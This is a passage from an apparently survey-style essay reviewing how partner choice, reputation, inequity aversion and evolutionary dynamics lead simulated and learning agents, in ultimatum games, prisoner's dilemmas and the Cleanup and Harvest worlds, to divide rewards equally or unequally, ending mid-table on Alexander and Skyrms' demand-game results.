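When agents could easily change partners, high producers received 66 percent of what they made with low producers, who received about 33 percent. Partners with the same productivity split equally. Outside options explain these shares. Two high producers make 4 units together and get 2 each on average, so a high producer will not accept less than 2 from any partner. A low producer can get 1 unit with another low producer. A mixed pair makes 3 units, which is just enough to give both what they could get elsewhere.

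When agents lost a lot by changing partners, whoever chose the split kept most of the total, even if their partner had produced most of it.

Debove and colleagues then gave each individual two small neural networks, one to set its offers and one to set its demands, and let productivity vary continuously between 1 and 2. The networks did not learn during an individual's life, but their connection strengths were inherited and could mutate. Individuals again ended up with what they contributed. They could also apply this rule to combinations of contributions that had never occurred before, because a network produces an offer for any combination.

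Partner choice therefore favours dividing by contribution, which gives equal shares only when contributions are equal. Many people would call dividing by contribution fair, but the 66–33 split would count as a failure in an experiment that measures only equality.

The simulated individuals apply the same rule to strangers as to everyone else, unlike the pairs of Q-learners that each settled on a private split. They also refuse offers that break the rule, but only because they can do better with other partners, and they would accept such offers if partners became hard to find. Anagnou and Salge do not count a regularity as a norm when each agent has found the same best response, and these populations fit that description well.

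DeScioli (2013) makes a related objection to partner choice as an explanation of human fairness. If the explanation were right, people's fairness judgements would follow supply and demand, but people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair. A defender could reply that the human sense of fairness evolved where people regularly swapped roles, and that people now apply the same standard to employers and landlords, whose roles are fixed. But then a person's present outside options would no longer predict what they consider fair.

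### Reputation and the limit at half

Refusing low offers can also benefit responders who cannot choose their partners, as in the reputation model by Nowak and colleagues. Each individual has a usual offer, *p*, and a minimum demand, *q*. A proposer offers *p* unless it knows that the responder has accepted less, in which case it offers that lower amount.

In simulations with 100 individuals, offers and demands stayed near zero when nobody knew about past deals, but rose close to half when enough of the population heard about each deal.

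Reputation raises demands in the model, but they stop rising at half because of a restriction on the strategies. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which *p* + *q* is at most 1, so no player can demand more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. If everyone uses the same strategy and their deals succeed, *p* must be at least as large as *q*. Then 2*q* is at most *p* + *q*, which is at most 1, so *q* cannot exceed half.

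Nowak and colleagues explain in a note that without this restriction, proposers who know exactly what each responder will accept end up giving away almost everything, because the responder is in effect making the offer. They consider this outcome unrealistic, but Debove and colleagues consider the restriction arbitrary.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) rebuilt the model without the restriction. Each individual inherits the minimum it demands as a responder, the offer it makes when it cannot see a responder's demand, and the highest demand it will meet when it can. The more often proposers could see a responder's demand, the more the division shifted towards the responder. Full visibility completely reversed the proposer's original advantage. They think there are good reasons why real offers stop near half, but their model does not include them.

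Partner choice could limit how much a responder can demand. In both models, a proposer has to play with whichever responder it meets. Suppose instead that it could walk away from a responder known to demand 0.8 and have an equal chance of either role at its next meeting. Its outside option would then be γ/2, the same as the responder's, so it should never give up more than 1 − γ/2. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the responder's share has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, whichever side has the better bargaining position. At 0.5, the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Reputation can still decide who gets the larger share within this range, but the range is narrow when switching partners loses little of the payoff's value.

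Reputation also creates an incentive to deceive. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that responders with high demands want proposers to know about them, while those with below-average demands would rather hide them. Both models take as given how much proposers know.

Hidden information can also undermine partner choice itself. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses agents that can rematch without penalty and can agree to assign roles at random. Some of these agents aim first for the largest total for the pair, and second for the largest share for themselves. If agents can see each other's preferences, those that get too little can leave, find one another and divide the largest total equally on average.

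If preferences are hidden, an agent cannot be sure that a new partner will keep to the proposed agreement, so it may stay in a bad match. Wang and Wu show that another kind of preference still does well. Agents with this preference value only partnerships with their own kind, and within those they try to maximise the total payoff. This keeps cooperation efficient but does not require the partners to share equally.

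### Favouring one partner over another

In games with more than two players, a proposer may need only some of the others to accept. Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2016), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, simulated a game with one proposer and two responders. If either responder accepted, the division took effect for all three, so the proposer could give one responder an acceptable share and the other almost nothing. Each agent also had a visible tag, and a proposer could offer one amount to the responder whose tag was more like its own and a different amount to the other.

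A thousand agents played with their neighbours in a network. At each step, one agent either copied the strategy of a neighbour, usually one with a higher payoff, or changed partners. To change partners, it picked the game that had given it the lowest payoff, cut its ties to the other two players and formed ties to two random agents.

When agents rarely changed partners, proposers favoured the similar responder. In one set of simulations, when partner changes made up 5 percent of steps, offers that only the similar responder accepted were 13.7 times as common as offers that only the other responder accepted. At 40 percent, they were 1.8 times as common. When changes were more frequent still, the offers to both responders rose to around a third, an equal split among the three agents.

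The pressure to make fairer offers came from neighbours leaving rather than from responders refusing offers. Stingy proposers lost neighbours and so played fewer games. Once partner changes were frequent, a responder's minimum demand had little effect on how many neighbours it kept.

The rule for leaving also explains why offers stopped at about a third. Agents play both roles and leave the game that has paid them least. Once responders get more than a third each, that game is usually one in which the agent proposed, so more generous offers no longer prevent others from leaving. Takesue and colleagues thus obtained equal shares with agents that regularly swap roles, which is the condition the two-player theory requires. Agents that compared partners in some other way might have settled on a different division.

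### Partner selection in reinforcement learning

In all these models, strategies spread by inheritance or imitation. A reinforcement learner instead learns only from its own rewards. Anastassacos and colleagues showed in 2020 that selfish reinforcement learners can learn to cooperate if they can choose their partners. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when this happens.

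Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's payoff depends on two positive numbers, *b* and *c*:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | *b* | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | *b* + *c* | *c* |

Defecting always earns *c* more than cooperating, and *b* is larger than *c*. The agents learn by a policy-gradient method. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent directly adjusts its probability of cooperating, making an action more likely the more reward followed it. Unlike a Q-learner, it doesn't keep a table of values.

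After each round, a fixed rule determines whether the pair stays together:

| Rule | When the pair stays together |
|---|---|
| Out-for-tat | Only if both cooperated |
| Reverse out-for-tat | Only if both defected |
| Always stay | After every round |
| Always switch | Never |

Under the last two rules, the average learning dynamics lead the whole population to defect, because an agent's behaviour has no effect on which partner it gets next and cooperating only lowers its payoff by *c*.

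Under out-for-tat, an agent that cooperates has a chance of keeping a cooperative partner. For two rounds, Russell and colleagues show that cooperation increases if

*b* × variance > 2*c*

The variance measures how much the agents' probabilities of cooperating differ. The left side is the expected gain from having a better partner in the second round, and the right side is what an agent gives up by cooperating in both rounds.

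Suppose *b* is 20 and *c* is 1, and half the agents cooperate 10 percent of the time while the other half cooperate 90 percent of the time. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, which cooperates with a probability of 0.5. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. Such partners come mostly from the cooperative half and cooperate again with a probability of 0.82. Since half of all partners cooperate in the first round, a cooperating agent's second-round partner cooperates with a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is 0.16 higher than for a defecting agent. The increase equals the variance in the agents' cooperation rates and is worth 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, which exceeds the cost of 2.

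If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and agents gain nothing by keeping a partner. If cooperation rates are spread evenly from never to always, the variance is 1/12 and the gain is 1.67, which is still slightly too small.

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so with two rounds the condition requires *b* to be more than eight times *c*. (Russell and colleagues state a bound of four times *c*, but their formula gives eight.) Longer interactions relax this requirement, since an agent can benefit from a good partner for more rounds.

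Reverse out-for-tat does equally well over two rounds. It keeps pairs of defectors together, so an agent is sure to leave a defecting partner only if it cooperates.

This mechanism weakens as agents learn to cooperate, because the differences between them shrink and so does the incentive to cooperate. The population therefore becomes more cooperative, but never fully cooperative.

The same need for differences between partners explains why responders in fixed roles could not protect themselves by leaving. Once all proposers made the same low offer, a responder could not find a better partner. Partner choice can protect responders only if proposers differ or agents change roles.

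### When information helps the exploiters

The rules in that model determine which pairs separate, but agents can also learn to select partners themselves. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Each agent had one network for playing the prisoner's dilemma and others for choosing whom to play. It could see the last 1, 5 or 10 actions of every candidate and, in some runs, an index number that identified each partner.

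Without these identities, agents cooperated about equally often no matter how many past actions they could see. With identities, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent of interactions when agents could see only one past action, compared with more than 50 percent when they could see 5 or 10. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to defecting agents learning to pick out partners that always cooperated and to avoid those that retaliated.

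In this experiment, a cooperator cannot turn down a defector that selects it. In the models of division, by contrast, the responder can refuse to deal, so partner choice protects it. Researchers call both arrangements partner selection, but they may have opposite effects, because the first lets an agent pick a victim and the second lets it leave an exploiter. Identifying information may also make exploitation easier in the ultimatum game, where a proposer that recognises an undemanding responder can seek it out and offer it little.

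Son and colleagues also ran experiments without partner selection, in which agents played randomly chosen neighbours in a network. Agents with many neighbours mostly learned to defect. Agents cooperated more in sparse networks, where each met only a few others. Having more potential partners is thus not an advantage if an agent cannot choose among them.

The studies by Russell and colleagues and by Son and colleagues measure cooperation in a symmetric dilemma, not how agents divide a gain. When two agents both cooperate, the game gives them the same payoff, and neither can ask for more. The results show that partner selection can help learners produce a joint benefit, but they are not evidence that learners would share it equally.

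The learners of de Jong and colleagues did divide a sum, but there the freedom to replace partners only helped to spread a standard that fixed fair agents had brought with them. To find out whether partner choice can create such a standard, an experimenter could let untrained agents play the ultimatum game and send them back to look for new partners whenever an offer is refused. With a discount factor of 0.9, the outside-option models predict very different divisions depending on the rules:

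| Rules of the experiment | Predicted offer |
|---|---|
| Chance assigns the roles at every meeting | About 0.45 |
| Roles are fixed, and responders hear offers only after meeting | Close to 0 |
| Roles are fixed, offers are public, and responders are scarce | Close to 1 |

If the agents offered about half under all three sets of rules, something other than their outside options would have to explain it.

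### Partners that nobody chooses

Agents that choose partners for fairness may also consider a partner's other qualities. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people usually chose the richer of two equally fair partners. Between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one, they preferred the fair one, especially if wealth was likely to change. Children, however, seem to avoid fair partners who are bad at the task, according to *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* (2020).

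Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, tested how such preferences affect a whole group. In their experiment, 336 people played in groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, the players formed pairs and decided how much to put into a common pot. Each player had either 75 or 25 units to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.7 for productive players and 1.3 for unproductive ones. The two partners then split the pot equally. The experimenters assigned partners in some groups and let players rank the kinds of partner they wanted in others.

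When players could choose their partners, 65 percent of first choices were for players who were both rich and productive. These players were paired with each other in 73 percent of rounds. Players who were both poor and unproductive ranked their own kind first in only 17 percent of rounds, but were paired with each other in 67 percent because nobody else wanted them as partners.

Contributions held steady in the groups that chose their partners but declined over time in those with assigned partners. But the rich and productive players earned more than they did with assigned partners, and the poor and unproductive players earned less.

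This result is compatible with the model in which strong individuals share equally with weak ones. Strength in that model affected only who made the offer, whereas in this experiment a weak partner also added less to the pot. Two rich and productive players who contribute everything get 127.5 units each, and two poor and unproductive ones get 32.5 each. A mixed pair has a pot of 160, so an equal split gives each player 80, which is 47.5 less than the stronger player would get with an equally strong partner.

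Stallen and colleagues fixed the equal split in advance, so a weaker player could not offer to take less in order to be chosen. If players could have negotiated, a stronger player with access to equally strong partners would have asked for at least 127.5 of the 160 units, leaving the weaker one with at most 32.5. Weak players could then have joined mixed pairs, but they would have earned no more than by pairing with each other.

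## Does learning to cooperate bring fairness, or must it be built in?

The prisoner's dilemma cannot separate learning to share from learning to work together, so researchers also use simulated worlds in which cooperating is a task that some agent must do. The best-known are Cleanup and Harvest, both used in Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In each, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point for each apple they eat.

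In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow in a field. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map and slows the apples' growth, stopping it completely above a certain level. Every episode starts with waste just above that level, so no apples grow until agents clear some of it. An agent has to leave the field to clean and gets no reward for doing so. If a few agents clean, the others do best by staying in the field.

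In Harvest, the danger is overpicking. The chance per step that an apple grows back in an empty cell is 5 percent with three or more apples nearby, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none. Picking the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. In both worlds, an agent can also fine another, in which case the agent loses 1 point and its target loses 50.

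Agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves do badly in the games Cleanup and Harvest. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), groups of these agents totaled about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

### Measuring who gets what

Total reward says nothing about how a group divides it, so researchers report equality separately. Most of them use the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and compares them with the total:

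G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. Suppose five agents collect 100 apples and end up with 40, 30, 30, 0 and 0. The differences within the ten pairs of agents add up to 220 apples, and the formula counts each pair twice, so G is 440/1,000 = 0.44. If the apples were divided equally, G would be 0. Papers often report equality as 1 − G, which is 0.56 here.

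Equality scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) divides by N − 1 instead of N, which lowers the equality of the same five agents to 0.45. The difference is largest in small groups. If one of two agents takes everything, equality is 0.5 when dividing by N, as Hughes and colleagues do, and 0 when dividing by N − 1.

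Another measure, Nash welfare, combines output and equality by taking the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, so a single very low reward pulls down the whole result. Adding 1 to each reward before taking the mean, and subtracting 1 afterward, avoids multiplying by zero. This gives about 7 for the five agents above and 20 for five agents with 20 apples each.

All of these measures are based on rewards, so they miss cases where two agents eat the same amount but one does all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues therefore also apply the Gini formula to the time each agent spends cleaning. Their Harvest results also show why equality alone is a poor target. Selfish pairs had the highest equality of any method, 0.99, but collected only 0.49 apples per step, compared with 0.72 for the best pairs.

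### Groups that live off a few cleaners

A simple way to get agents to cooperate in Cleanup is to reward each agent for what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested this with five agents, giving each a bonus that rose with the average reward of the other four. The group collected 1,530 apples, more than with any other method in the comparison. But the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout the run. The richest collected a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The agents averaged about 300 apples each, but their Nash welfare, which for a given average is lower when rewards are less equal, was only 70.

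Two other experiments had similar results. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents to maximise the group's total reward. Only two learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient rose to nearly 0.8. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on each pair's average reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples in all ten runs.

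This is expected, because an agent trained on the group's total reward gets the same reward whoever eats an apple. It therefore has no incentive to avoid cleaning the river all the time, or to take a turn if another agent is already cleaning.

Selfish pairs also split into a cleaner and an eater in all ten of Wei and colleagues' runs. A selfish agent may clean because it will get a few of the apples that its cleaning makes possible, and its partner can then eat without cleaning. Learning to cooperate, whether from selfish or shared rewards, did not bring equal shares in these experiments.

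### Putting inequity aversion into the reward

Hughes and colleagues built fairness in by adding Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to each agent's reward. The original formula compares final payoffs, which causes a problem in a world where rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple would look ahead of everybody, and a step later it would look equal again. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade:

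smoothed reward = fading factor × previous smoothed reward + reward now

At every step, an agent loses α times its average shortfall against the others' smoothed rewards and β times its average lead over them. Each agent can see everyone's smoothed rewards. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

Even a β of 0.05 can add up to a large penalty, because it applies at each step for as long as the agent is ahead. Wang and colleagues, in their follow-up, used a fading factor of 0.975 and a discount factor of 0.99. With those values, an agent that eats one apple while nobody else eats incurs a total penalty of 0.05/(1 − 0.975 × 0.99), or about 1.4. The apple is worth 1, so eating alone is a net loss. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people's aversion is never this strong.

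An agent with this aversion can avoid the penalty by not eating, or it can help the others to eat too. Cleaning does the latter, and Hughes and colleagues argue that trial and error finds this out quickly. Aversion to being behind works differently, because it gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead. The two kinds of aversion succeeded in different worlds:

| | Averse to being ahead | Averse to being behind |
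|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement, but most of the group must be averse | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five are averse | Large improvement, even with one averse agent in five |

In Harvest, cooperating means holding back, and a fine discourages overpicking as it happens. In Cleanup, a fine may drive an agent out of the field, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In both games, the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalties. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because it turns damage the group would suffer much later into a penalty the agent feels now.

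Each fine used to keep order takes 51 points from the group, and Hughes and colleagues report that their Harvest groups lost huge amounts this way. Mohamed and colleagues got an even worse result with seven agents in a version of Harvest. Their inequity-averse agents, which could see each other's true rewards, nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total averaged −1,935. Whether aversion to being behind protects a common resource or makes agents fight thus seems to depend on the details of the environment and the strength of the aversion.

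Hughes and colleagues built inequity aversion into their agents, and the agents cooperated more as a result. The cooperation hypothesis proposes the reverse, that a life of cooperation produces the aversion. Their experiment shows that inequity aversion can be useful to a group once its members have it, which might help explain why it would persist.

Agents averse to unequal rewards may still divide the work unequally. In Hughes and colleagues' successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did large amounts of cleaning throughout. In Wei and colleagues' two-agent version, inequity-averse pairs had fairly high equality of rewards (0.60) but low equality of cleaning (0.22). The free rider mostly left some apples for its partner instead of helping to clean the river.

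Mohamed and colleagues got agents to share both the apples and the cleaning. An agent never sees the others' rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards. They also added a forecast of what each agent is about to earn. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. With inequity aversion and the forecast, each of the five agents collected about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Nash welfare was 270, and the group collected about 12 percent fewer apples than the group that split into eaters and cleaners.

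However, cooperation collapsed when the agents could see only the part of the map around them, because the forecast then relied on views of different parts. This made the agents react to leads that did not exist.

### What evolution selects for

If designers can write a social preference into an agent, selection might also produce one. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a very small neural network that turned all the agents' recent rewards into a bonus or a penalty. The network could express altruism, inequity aversion, or indifference. While the agents learned to play through reinforcement learning, a slower process copied and mutated the networks that did well.

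The outcome in Cleanup depended on how Wang and colleagues arranged the selection:

| Whose preference it is | Who plays together | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own | Random groups | No better than without any social preference |
| Each agent has its own | Cooperators with cooperators | High |
| All five players share one | Random groups | Equally high |

In the first two arrangements, a network spread if its owner earned a lot. An agent in a random group gains nothing by caring about the others, so the preferences stayed selfish. Grouping cooperators together removed this problem, much as partner choice does, except that the experimenters formed the groups by ranking agents on how much they had recently cleaned. In the third arrangement, a shared network spread if the five players together earned a lot.

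The third arrangement therefore selects for total reward, so fairness can arise only if it happens to raise the total, which it apparently did not in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues interpret the network that evolved in Cleanup as a simple one that makes other agents' rewards rewarding, which is altruism without any comparison of shares. Equality in Cleanup was unstable during training and generally lower than in Harvest, even when the group did well. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complex, and its best-performing version had very high equality. However, Wei and colleagues' results with selfish pairs show that equality is easy to reach there.

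This is about the closest test of the cooperation hypothesis in learning agents so far, and the result does not favour it. Selection for success at a cooperative task made agents value others' gains rather than dislike inequality. But the test is imperfect. In Brosnan's hypothesis, the aversion to inequality benefits the individual, which can leave a partner that takes too much. Wang and colleagues' agents couldn't leave anyone, and the selection that worked acted on whole groups.

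Designers make a similar selection when they tune a system. When Mohamed and colleagues chose the best of many settings in Cleanup by total apples, agents that received the others' true rewards did better, but when they chose by Nash welfare, agents that estimated those rewards did better.

### Altruism and fairness do different jobs

Wei and colleagues combined the two preferences in one formula, which makes it possible to vary them separately. For two agents, the quantity that each tries to maximise is

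U = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the rewards that the two agents go on to collect. In this formula α measures selfishness, so a low α means strong altruism. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average and inequality does not matter. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality. In their main Cleanup experiment, Wei and colleagues used an α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.2. With that α, an agent values three ways of dividing 100 apples as follows:

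| Own share, other's share | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 100 | 70 | 17 |

A purely altruistic agent with these numbers would rather give its partner everything than split equally. This helps explain Wei and colleagues' results when they varied α. More altruism led to more cleaning, but equality fell sharply when α became extremely small. Lowering ρ hardly changed the total amount of cleaning, but it made both the rewards and the work more equal.

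When the two agents had both preferences, they both cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten when they had only inequity aversion. But pairs are an easy case, because an agent that wants to help knows whom to help, and no third agent can free-ride on them both.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents to maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's rewards, rather than the sum of the rewards themselves. One more apple raises the logarithm about forty times as much for an agent with 2 apples as for one with 100, so the objective rises most when the poorest agent gets the apple. All seven agents learned to harvest, the Gini coefficient stayed low, and the group collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for the group that maximised the plain sum.

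Fairness tripled output in one experiment and reduced it by 12 percent in another. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues' comparison group learned so badly. When agents share one total, each gets credit for apples it had nothing to do with, and several of the seven agents ended up doing nothing useful. The logarithm gives less weight to rich agents' rewards, which makes the learning signal clearer. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that apples were too plentiful in their world for real competition, so they haven't shown that the fair division would last if apples were scarce.

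### Putting fairness into the rules

Fairness can come from outside the agents. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves the agents selfish and adds a mediator, a separate learner that can only decide who moves first. In one example, two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The player who gets their preference receives 2 and the other receives 1, while both get nothing if they go separately. Whoever moves first picks their favourite, and the other follows. Over ten evenings, a player who always moved first would collect 20 and the other 10. If they took turns moving first, each would collect 15.

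Here the agents don't become any fairer, since each leader still picks what it likes best. In other games, a leader can choose between a selfish action and a fair one. Fixed alternation fails in those games if the agents know when the game will end. The last leader loses nothing by being selfish, so the leader before it can't expect fairness in return for its own, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first leader. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator instead records what each agent has earned and can choose a fair leader to lead again, so even an agent that cares only about itself benefits from acting fairly.

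The mediator is fair because its designers set it to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent. The experiment is good evidence that selfish learners adapt to a fair institution, but the designers built in the institution's fairness.

### Fair offers that nobody defends

An agent's own fairness reward can also undermine enforcement. In the follow-up to *Decoding fairness*, Zhang and colleagues gave each Q-learner in the ultimatum game two tables, one for money and one for fairness. The fairness table receives a fixed reward whenever both players end the round with the same payoff. Each agent acts on a weighted average of the two tables, with the weight on fairness ranging from 0 to 1. The possible offers and thresholds are the same as before, but each agent now keeps one role throughout.

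With a fairness reward of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, the agents mostly settled on half, as they did without a fairness reward. At a weight of 0.5, proposers always offered half, but responders were more often willing to accept 0.3 than to insist on 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, proposers still offered half and most responders again insisted on it.

The immediate rewards explain most of this pattern:

| Weight on fairness | Proposer offers 0.3 and responder accepts | Proposer offers half | Responder accepts 0.3 | Responder refuses 0.3 |
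|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

(The second and third columns give the proposer's weighted reward, and the last two give the responder's.)

At a weight of 0.2, the proposer prefers a low offer if the responder will accept it, and the responder refuses low offers only to get better ones later. At 0.5, the proposer is indifferent between a low offer and half, so the risk of refusal is enough to make it offer half, and the responder no longer needs to threaten refusal. The responder then sees a low offer only when the proposer explores at random, about once in 300 rounds, and accepting that offer earns more than refusing it. Above a weight of 0.6, refusing a low offer is worth more than accepting it even in the short run.

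That last step depends on a peculiarity of the model, which gives the fairness reward even when a deal fails, because both players then get an equal payoff of zero. A responder rewarded only for equality would therefore do as well with no deal as with an even split.

At the moderate weight, every proposer offers an equal split, but most responders would accept less, which the offers alone don't reveal. A fairness norm includes enforcement, and if a selfish proposer joined this population and offered 0.3, few responders would refuse at first. Giving the fairness reward only to responders avoids this problem if the reward and its weight are high enough. Responders then refuse low offers, so selfish proposers learn to offer half.

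### Fairness among strangers

A built-in reward shapes what an agent learns, but it has no further effect once training stops. The agent then follows habits it learned with particular partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of tests for how well such habits work with strangers. Agents train in a world such as Cleanup, then play there with strangers that the experimenters trained separately. The tested agents do not learn during the test. The strangers are a minority in some tests and a majority in others. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

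Fixed roles do badly under these conditions. Suppose a group of five agents has learned to survive with two cleaners and three eaters. If a test draws five agents at random from this group, with repeats allowed, there will be fewer than two cleaners about a third of the time. If the test instead uses five copies of one agent chosen at random, there will be no cleaners three-fifths of the time.

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish learners with "prosocial" ones that shared their rewards during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In several games they had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them in the test. Yet in Cleanup only the prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random. Hughes and colleagues suspected that their own agents could also be exploited. They describe those averse to being ahead as "quite exploitable", since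 these agents sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when nearly the whole group shared the aversion.

The agents of Hughes and colleagues could see everyone's smoothed rewards, but *Melting Pot* withholds such information during tests. This is a further obstacle to testing similar agents, because any that rely on this information to decide when to clean would have to decide without it.

The main score in *Melting Pot* is the average reward of the tested agents, so a group in which one agent takes everything scores as high as one that shares the same total equally. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also focuses on unfamiliar partners, and *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a later contest, describes the same kind of average. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends the approach to language-model agents, pairing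 them with new partners in situations their designers have not seen. A high score in these tests is evidence that agents can cooperate with strangers, but it doesn't indicate whether they treat those strangers fairly.

Leibo and colleagues measured equality among the strangers as a secondary result. Prosocial agents usually did not reduce it, except in a game based on Chicken. In that game, they greatly raised the strangers' average reward but made rewards slightly less equal, probably because only some of the strangers found a prosocial agent to exploit.

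One could test directly for a fairness norm by moving one agent from Mohamed and colleagues' equal-sharing group into a group of four agents that only eat. If the agent had learned a routine that works when everyone does a fifth of the cleaning, it would keep cleaning while the others ate, but if it enforced a norm, it would stop cleaning or fine them.

Fairness can also fail among familiar partners when the situation changes. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) presents a program that searches for such failures. It runs a trained team, keeps the episodes with the most unequal rewards, and recombines and alters them to find worse ones. It measures equality by Jain's index, which is the square of the total reward divided by the number of agents times the sum of the squared rewards. The index is 1 when all rewards are equal. In one test world, three predators chase a prey, and each loses points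 according to its distance from the prey. If two stay close and lose 2 points each while the third lags and loses 20, the index is 24²/(3 × 408), or about 0.47.

With the same number of trial runs, FairTest found on average more than three times as many unfair episodes as the best rival method. This shows that a handful of ordinary test runs can miss many episodes in which a team treats one member badly. The teams had trained for total reward, not fairness, so the study does not show that trained fairness breaks down.

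Some of these episodes may be harmless, because FairTest judges each one separately. If the predators took turns lagging behind, every chase would count as a failure even though their losses evened out over time. Mohamed and colleagues average rewards over many episodes for this reason. They looked for turn-taking in a game where some agents must take a loss to pull a lever so that others can escape through a door. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents took the loss each time. Giving the agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread the losses, but the groups then earned only about a quarter of the best possible total, because the agents weren't told whose turn it was.

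## When do learning populations settle on unequal shares?

Identical agents with no preference for fairness can end up dividing equally or unequally, depending on the demands they start with. In the demand game over 10 units, two agents each claim 3, 5 or 7, and receive their claims only if the claims total 10 or less. Suppose a large population plays the game with random partners, and a third of the agents make each demand. Agents that demand 3 always get it, because 3 fits with any claim. Those that demand 5 succeed with two-thirds of their partners and earn 3.33 on average. Those that demand 7 succeed only with the third that demand 3, and earn 2.33 on average. If agents copy the demand that earns most, demanding 5 spreads.

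*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) describes such copying with a rule called the replicator dynamics. Each generation, the rule multiplies the share of agents making a demand by what that demand earns, then divides by the population's average earnings. The average here is 2.89, so agents demanding 5 grow from 33 to 38 percent of the population in one generation, while those demanding 7 shrink to 27 percent. The equal demand earns more as more agents adopt it, until everyone demands 5 and earns 5.

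A population can also get stuck in a mix of unequal demands. If 3/7 of the agents demand 3 and 4/7 demand 7, both kinds earn 3 on average. A newcomer that demands 5 succeeds only with the agents that demand 3, so it earns 2.14. If more agents switch to 7, they meet each other more often and earn less than 3, which pushes the population back to the original mix. On average, this mix wastes 4 of the 10 units, because about a third of all meetings are between two agents that demand 7 and get nothing, and almost a fifth are between two that demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed.

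The starting mix decides which state a population reaches. Applying the replicator rule to five starting points gives these results:

| Demand 3 at the start | Demand 5 | Demand 7 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | All demand 5 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | All demand 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | Unequal mix |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | All demand 5 |
| 80% | 2% | 18% | Unequal mix |

Demanding 5 pays better than demanding 3 whenever fewer than 40 percent of the population demand 7. A population that starts with a majority demanding 7 can still settle on equal shares, because these agents earn so little from each other that their numbers soon fall, but enough agents must still be demanding 5 when that happens. A population that mostly demands 3 can also end up with unequal shares, since agents that demand 3 leave 7 for the few that demand it.

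Alexander and Skyrms estimated how often equal division wins by starting 100,000 simulated populations from random mixes. Their agents divided ten dimes and could demand any whole number of them:

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 62,209 |
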